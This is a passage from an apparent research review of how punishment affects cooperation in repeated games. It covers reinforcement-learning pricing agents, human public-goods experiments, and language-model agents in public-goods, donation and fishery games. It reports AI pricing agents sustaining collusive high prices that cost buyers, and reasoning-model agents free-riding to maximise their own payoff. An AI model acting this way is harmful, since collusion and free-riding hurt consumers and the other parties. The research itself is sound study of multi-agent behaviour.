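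Punishing also costs more in some games than in others. A price war lowers the punisher's own profit, while a trading agent that punished by selling an asset a few steps earlier lost almost nothing.

Whether undercutting is profitable also depends on the learning algorithm. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (Frick, 2026) used the same pricing game with soft actor-critic, a more advanced algorithm that can set any price within a range. After 50,000 periods of training, a one-period price cut was unprofitable in only 36% of cases, compared with 92% of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso's pairs. When the cut was profitable, the agent that made it usually gained 1% or less.

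Even the 36% may overstate how often agents punished, because a price cut gains little when prices are close to the competitive level and can be unprofitable without any punishment. After 10,000 periods, when prices were still close to that level, the share was about 41%. Frick also tried PPO, the algorithm that produced punishment in Koulouris and Campajola's game. In the pricing game, PPO agents earned high profits without punishing, by charging high prices whatever the other seller did.

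Tests with learning switched off show what an agent does now, but not whether cooperation would be stable among agents that keep learning. A punished agent might return to cooperating, or it might eventually find the more profitable plan. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso describe an experiment in which Calvano and colleagues gave trained agents new partners and let them keep learning. The agents lost most of their extra profit, then regained part of it over tens of thousands of periods.

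### When cooperation harms buyers

Cooperation between sellers comes at the buyers' expense. In the pricing game, when both sellers charge p, the buyers' benefit beyond what they pay is

0.25 · ln(1 + 2e^((2 − p)/0.25))

by the standard formula for this type of demand. This gives the following values per period:

| | Price | Sellers' joint profit | Buyers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1.47 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
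| Average of the trained pairs | 1.78 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| Monopoly | 1.93 | 0.68 | 0.33 |

At the trained pairs' average price, sellers gain about 0.20 and buyers lose about 0.27 compared with competition. Efficiency includes only the agents' own rewards, so by that measure the monopoly price is the best outcome, and a penalty that stabilised it would count as a success.

Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games*, tried to prevent such cooperation by penalising retaliation. During training, they reduced an agent's reward in proportion to how much its behaviour changed after a rival's price cut. They also added invented experiences in which an agent undercut its rival and the rival did not respond. On a scale where 0 is competitive profit and 1 is monopoly profit, pairs trained without either change scored 0.88. The penalty alone lowered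 the score partway, the invented experiences alone made little difference, and the two together lowered it to 0.003.

In a test that forced a price cut, agents trained with a stronger penalty and no invented experiences did not respond. This experiment is better evidence that retaliation matters than an observed price drop is, because the researchers changed the incentive to retaliate and measured the resulting profits. They needed both measures, which suggests that high prices also depended on agents not discovering that undercutting was profitable.

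The same treatment could do harm in a shared fishery, where retaliation may protect the stock. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that designers can choose which actions count as defection and so target only coordination that hurts outsiders. But designers must then know who is affected, and the agents' own rewards do not contain that information.

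## Public-goods experiments with people and with language models

In the pricing game, sellers can punish only by defecting in return. Economists have tested penalties separate from defection on people since the early 1990s. Most of these experiments use the public-goods game, in which each member of a group decides how much to pay into a shared fund. People usually contribute more when they can punish each other, but they don't always end up with more money, because punishing is expensive. Some language models that played the game contributed less when punishment was available.

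### One round with four players

Four players each start a round with 20 points and simultaneously decide how many to contribute to a shared fund. Every player, including those who contributed nothing, then receives 0.4 points for each point in the fund. A contributed point is therefore worth 1.6 points to the group but only 0.4 to the player who contributed it.

In the second half of the round, the players see one another's contributions and can punish. Each point that a player spends takes 3 points from a target of its choice. Suppose that one player keeps all its points and the other three contribute everything:

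| | Each contributor | The free-rider | Whole group |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four contribute 20 | 32 | – | 128 |
| Three contribute 20, one keeps everything | 24 | 44 | 116 |
| The same, after each contributor spends 2 points on punishment | 22 | 26 | 92 |
| Nobody contributes | – | 20 | 80 |

A free-rider earns 44 points instead of the 32 from contributing. The gain is 12 points however much the others contribute, so both greed and fear are motives to free-ride, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma. If each contributor spends 2 points punishing the free-rider, the free-rider ends up with 26 points, 6 fewer than from contributing.

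Punishment uses 6 of the contributors' points and takes 18 from the free-rider. This 24-point loss leaves the group with 92, not far above the 80 it would have if nobody contributed. If the free-rider contributes fully from then on, the group gains 12 points per round and needs two rounds to make up the loss, so contributions can rise while the players get poorer. Each contributor would also prefer the other two to do the punishing, which is called second-order free-riding.

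### Punishment raises contributions

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, asked whether people who share a resource can enforce their own agreements without an outside authority. Participants could pay to punish one another, and the researchers studied punishment both alone and combined with face-to-face discussion. Groups stayed together for an unknown number of rounds, and members could build reputations. This gave even a selfish player a reason to punish, because a reformed free-rider would benefit the punisher in later rounds.

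Fehr and Gächter tried to remove that reason in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (1999), the working paper for a study published in 2000. They had 112 students play in groups of four, with the contribution rules from the example above. Everyone played ten rounds with punishment and ten without, in varying order, and knew which round was the last. In some sessions, the groups stayed together. In others, the computer reshuffled them after every round, so a punisher was unlikely to benefit if the target later contributed more. Each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for the round. The cost to the punisher rose from 1 token for one point to 30 tokens for ten.

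| Average contribution out of 20 | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed groups | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| Reshuffled groups | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

Contributions fell towards zero without punishment but held steady or rose with it. In the last round with punishment, 82.5% of the people in fixed groups contributed everything they had. When the same people played without punishment, 53% contributed nothing in the last round.

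People punished a player more heavily the further that player's contribution fell below the others' average. In fixed groups, a player who contributed at least 14 tokens less than the others received 6.8 punishment points on average, and so lost about two thirds of the round's earnings. Purely selfish players would not have behaved like this. They would never pay to punish a stranger or to punish in the last round, and since everyone could work this out, nobody would fear punishment. Fehr and Gächter think people punish out of anger, which makes them carry out threats that a selfish player would drop.

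Public-goods experiments also explain why a separate penalty might work better than defecting in return. Many people are willing to contribute if others do. When they can't punish a free-rider, their only response is to contribute less, which encourages the other contributors to cut back too. A penalty lets them target the free-rider and keep contributing.

When punishment became available after ten rounds without it, people's contributions jumped in the next round, before anyone had a chance to punish. This shows that people anticipated punishment, which naive learners cannot do. Contributions dropped just as abruptly when the researchers removed punishment, much as cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma collapsed when Baumann and colleagues switched off their planner.

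### Earnings after the cost of punishment

Punishment left Fehr and Gächter's participants better off only if higher contributions earned them more tokens than they spent on punishing and lost to being punished. Each extra token in the fund added 0.6 tokens to the group's earnings, so the rise in contributions from 7.5 to 17.0 tokens in fixed groups added 5.7 tokens per person per round. In reshuffled groups, the rise added 4.7.

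The largest test of this trade-off is by Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025), in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They recruited 7,100 people online and varied 14 features of the game, including group size (2 to 20), number of rounds (1 to 30) and whether players could chat. For every combination of the other 13 features, they ran the game with and without punishment. They explored 160 such pairs first and then tested their conclusions on 20 new ones, with 8 to 12 repetitions of each.

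They measured earnings on a scale where 0 means that nobody contributes and 1 means that everybody contributes everything, with the costs of punishment deducted:

| | Contributions, no punishment | Contributions, punishment | Earnings score, no punishment | Earnings score, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set of games | 73% | 80% | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| New games | 74% | 82% | 0.72 | 0.68 |

On average, people contributed more but earned less. The fall in earnings was clear in the first set but only borderline in the second. If players only contributed, the earnings score would equal the share of their money they contributed. In the first set, contributions of 80% would therefore have scored about 0.80 instead of 0.63, so punishment lowered the score by about 0.17, more than twice what it had added by raising contributions.

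Alsobay and colleagues' results look so much worse than Fehr and Gächter's partly because punishment had less room to raise contributions. Without punishment, Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups contributed 38% of their tokens and their reshuffled groups 19%, while Alsobay and colleagues' participants already contributed 73%.

The measured effect of punishment also varied widely between games. In the new games, punishment cut the earnings score from 0.72 to 0.40 under one set of rules and raised it from 0.63 to 0.81 under another. These are the extremes of 20 noisy estimates, so they probably overstate the true range. Alsobay and colleagues calculate that differences between the games account for only about 37% of the variation in the measured effects. Still, the differences were systematic enough that a statistical model fitted to the first set of games explained 53% of the variation in earnings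 across the new games. The average forecast of 53 academics explained 2%, and none of the 553 forecasters did better than the model.

### When punishment is worth its cost

Communication was the most important feature for predictions in Alsobay and colleagues' model. Scrambling the information about which groups could chat raised the model's prediction error by 60%, compared with 18% for the next most important feature. Punishment consistently worked better in groups that could chat. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that players who can talk agree on what they expect of one another, coordinate who punishes whom and avoid arbitrary punishment. The messages that MATE and DRIVE agents exchange contain only tokens or reward differences, so the agents cannot use them to agree on a standard.

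The second most important feature was whether players' money started in their own accounts or in the shared fund. Starting it in the fund made punishment more worthwhile if players could withdraw any amount, but less worthwhile if they had to withdraw everything or nothing. The starting amount is the same either way, so this effect would be hard to derive from payoffs alone.

Punishment was more beneficial in longer games, but only if players could communicate. Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) found that punishment raises earnings in long games, because people seldom need to carry out the threat once everyone contributes. Alsobay and colleagues' games lasted at most 30 rounds, so their results would not have shown any benefit that takes longer to appear.

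The number of coins a punishment removed per coin spent made almost no difference to the model's predictions. This is surprising because, in the payoff tables for learning agents, the size of the penalty determines whether agents gain by cooperating. The range tested may be part of the reason, since each coin spent on punishment always removed between 1 and 4 coins. People also choose how much to spend, so they can make up for a weak punishment by spending more, whereas a MATE agent's token has a fixed size. Alsobay and colleagues add that their model may have failed to capture the effect.

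### Punishing contributors and punishing back

People sometimes punish cooperators as well as free-riders. Among Fehr and Gächter's students, players who contributed more than the average received some punishment, though much less than those who contributed too little. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008) ran the game in cities around the world and found that this antisocial punishment was rare in some and common in others. Where it is common, players can't reliably avoid punishment by contributing more. Some of Schmid and colleagues' learning agents also fined cooperators, but they did so because it increased their reward, whereas people give up money to do it.

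A punished player may also want revenge. Fehr and Gächter made revenge difficult because participants never learned who had punished them and the screen listed the other players in a new random order each round. Nikiforakis (2008) let players respond directly to those who had punished them. Cooperators then became less willing to punish free-riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment.

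Anger seems to drive both punishment and counter-punishment. Kamei and Tabero (2025), in *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, analysed what participants said to each other during the game. People punished mainly out of anger at low contributions, and those they punished struck back out of anger at being punished. If anger makes the threat of punishment credible, as Fehr and Gächter argue, it may be hard to get punishment of low contributors without counter-punishment.

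Revenge is not always the deciding factor, though. In some of Alsobay and colleagues' games, but not others, players learned who had punished them. This feature was not among the best predictors of whether punishment helped.

### Rewards between people

A reward can give the same incentive as a punishment without reducing the group's total earnings. Rand and colleagues (2009) found that people who could reward each other over repeated rounds contributed about as much as people who could punish, and earned more.

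Alsobay and colleagues' participants gave nearly twice as many rewards as punishments, about 29,800 against 15,500. Punishment did less harm, or more good, in games where players could also reward each other. The study does not establish why, but players with both options may have saved punishment for the worst offenders.

### Language models that can punish

In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) had twelve language models play the game described at the start of this section. Each group was four copies of the same model, playing for ten rounds. The models were small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card, so the results are weak evidence about the leading models of 2026.

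Eight of the eleven models with complete results began by contributing about half their points, much as people do. When people cannot punish, they contribute less and less over time. Only one of the eleven models did the same, while seven contributed more by the end than at the start and three never changed. Most of the groups of models therefore had little free-riding for punishment to deter.

In four of the nine models that Bin Tareaf could compare, last-round contributions were lower when punishment was available, in one case by more than half of the 20 points. Most models punished in nearly every game, and a typical agent spent 2.5 points per round on punishing others. That would take another 7.5 points from its targets, for a total loss of 10 points per agent. Full cooperation earns each player 12 points more than no cooperation, so this much punishment would destroy most of the benefit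 of cooperating.

Contributions fell furthest in the models that spent the most on punishment. Agents may punish more when contributions are already falling, so this does not show that punishment caused the fall. Two models never punished, and their contributions stayed the same, but both had also contributed a constant amount when punishment was unavailable.

Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, tested Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters in the game that Herrmann and colleagues had used. Contributions again stayed flat or rose. Models contributed more when told that the game might continue indefinitely than when told it would end, but they did not cut their contributions in the last round. Teo concludes that a model recognises the kind of game it is in, picks a matching level of cooperation and then sticks to it without learning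 from the other players. If so, punishment would do little to change how much a model contributes.

Allowing punishment slightly lowered contributions in Teo's experiment as well. The models tended to punish high contributors, except for the largest, which punished low ones. Unlike people, the models did not retaliate. The experiment tested only one family of models, so it is hard to tell whether punishment becomes better targeted as models get larger.

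Small changes to the instructions can also have large effects. When Bin Tareaf swapped the order of the two actions in the prompt for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, one model's cooperation rate fell by 58 percentage points. Asking another model to reason step by step before answering lowered its rate by 99 points. A result from one prompt is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave under another.

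### Rules that models write for themselves

*Internal vs. External* (2026) let agents discuss which rules their group should have. In 30 discussions across three environments, agents often proposed penalties, which they wanted the simulation or an overseer to impose. They never proposed a rule that required one agent to give up something of its own to punish another. An automated search that evolved rules by trial and error did arrive at punishment between agents.

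The agents' preference is sensible in one respect, because an overseer's penalties, like MATE's automatic ones, remove the temptation to leave punishing to others. But agents with different owners may have no overseer that all the owners accept.

Models may also set penalties too low. *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) assigned strategies such as defecting or punishing to groups of eight agents, which could later switch strategies. Defectors took over by the second round of switching when the model decided how severe punishment should be. The agents moved to cooperative strategies when the researchers set high penalties, as Boyd and Richerson's theory predicts.

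### Models that reward where people punish

In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) let agents choose between two groups in every round, only one of which allowed members to reward and punish each other. Seven copies of a model played for 15 rounds. Each had 20 tokens for contributions and 20 for sanctions, and the contributions to each group grew by 60% before its members shared them equally. A token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and a token spent on punishment took away 3.

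The design follows an experiment that Gürerk and colleagues (2006) ran with people, in which nearly everyone eventually moved to the group with sanctions. Most of the conventional language models that Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues tested also tended to choose that group, and some contributed as much as people did.

Rewards in this game only move tokens around, so without punishment an agent would earn an average of 40 tokens plus 0.6 for each token contributed. The gap between that figure and actual earnings shows how much punishment destroyed:

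| | Average contribution | Earnings without punishment losses | Actual earnings | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Gürerk and colleagues) | 18.3 | – | – | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 51.2 | 46.8 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.2 | 48.1 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 48.9 | 41.4 | 0.50 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 43.2 | 39.8 | 0.60 |
| o3-mini (high reasoning) | 12.6 | 47.5 | 37.0 | 0.88 |

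Llama contributed more than any other model, but GPT-4o earned more than Llama because it hardly ever punished. The o3-mini agents contributed well over half their tokens but ended up with fewer than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed or punished. The o3-mini result comes from a single run, while most of the others are averages of five.

Every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished more often. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues wonder whether the models understand deterrence and whether their cooperation would last. Cooperation lasted for 15 rounds among copies of the same conventional model, but these groups contained no determined free-rider, so the experiment did not test whether rewards could sustain cooperation despite one.

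The reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the conventional ones. Agents based on o1-mini often chose the group without sanctions and explained that contributing nothing would maximise their own payoff. All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, but newer models also defected in Tewolde and colleagues' 2026 tests unless they had an added mechanism.

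### Punishment across generations of agents

A group might learn to use punishment well if its members could pass on what worked. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, tested this with a donation game. Twelve agents met in pairs, and one agent in each pair could give up some of its resources so that the other received twice that amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how generous its partner had recently been to others. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived, and new agents read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. The experiment ran for ten generations.

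In a second version, the donor could also spend resources to take twice as much from its partner. The effect depended on the model:

| | Encounters with punishment | Effect on average final resources |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.06% | Higher |
| GPT-4o | 1.65% | Little change |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.29% | Much lower |

The Gemini agents punished far too often and became poorer, while the Claude agents punished at most a handful of times in thousands of encounters. The threat of punishment can still deter even if it is never carried out, as it does when everybody contributes in the public-goods game.

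Chance could also explain Claude's improvement. Vallinder and Hughes ran each version only five times, and the results varied widely. Without punishment, cooperation grew in the three Claude runs where the first generation gave away at least half its resources on average, and failed in the two where it gave slightly less. The version with punishment could have had a higher average because its runs happened to start with more generous strategies.

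### A greedy newcomer

Like the other experiments, *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a group can establish cooperation, but it also tests whether established cooperation survives a partner that does not reciprocate. In one of its three scenarios, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Agents choose their catch in private, see what everyone took and then talk. The other two scenarios, a pasture and a polluted river, use the same arithmetic.

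In the newcomer test, four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a sustainable pattern. A fifth then joined, with instructions to maximise its own profit and no information about what the others had agreed.

| | Five ordinary agents | Four agents and a greedy newcomer |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which the resource lasted 12 months | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| Average months survived | 9.3 | 6.6 |
| Average total catch per agent | 66.0 | 34.8 |
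| Equality (100 = all equal) | 94.4 | 71.7 |

The survival rates correspond to 8 and 5 runs out of 15, so they differ by only three runs. The fall in equality is more convincing. The newcomer misses the first three months, but that alone would lower the score by only about five points.

The group could punish the newcomer only by talking to it or overfishing in return. Talking sometimes worked, as in one run where the newcomer took a large catch at first and then cut back after the others explained their limit. The newcomer experiment is some of the most direct evidence that cooperation without penalties is fragile when an outsider exploits it. But Piatti and colleagues did not test letting the group fine the newcomer, and it would be rash to assume that fines would have helped, given the results with Gemini and the smaller models.

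### Prompted agents and trained agents

People start out fairly cooperative but give up when they see others free-ride, and punishment interrupts that decline. Most of the small models kept contributing anyway, so punishing was costly and could achieve little. Reasoning models such as o1-mini came closest to the human decline, as their contributions eventually collapsed. However, they often avoided the group with sanctions, so punishment could seldom stop them from free-riding.

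In all of these experiments, players are told about a penalty and can respond however they like. A person sees a smaller payment on the screen. A language model's next prompt states that it has lost points, but its parameters don't change. MATE and DRIVE agents are instead trained on the penalty, which makes the penalised action less likely even if the agent can't identify the reason for the penalty. A language model that doesn't respond to fines reported in its prompt might therefore still learn from them in training. Tran and Yu's pricing models, for instance, learned to keep prices high against an opponent that punished price cuts.

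Fehr and Gächter's participants contributed more as soon as punishment became possible, so the threat alone could keep them cooperating. But a learner that responds only to penalties it has received may drift back towards defection once everyone cooperates and the penalties stop, and then need penalising again. Experiments with people or prompted models cannot show how often this happens, because the frequency depends on the training algorithm, the learning rate and how much the agents still explore.

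Another difference is that punishment uses up people's real money, whereas a MATE penalty is only a number in training. MATE's efficiency scores leave out tokens. If owners had to settle penalties in money or computing time, those scores would be like a public-goods study that reported contributions but not earnings.
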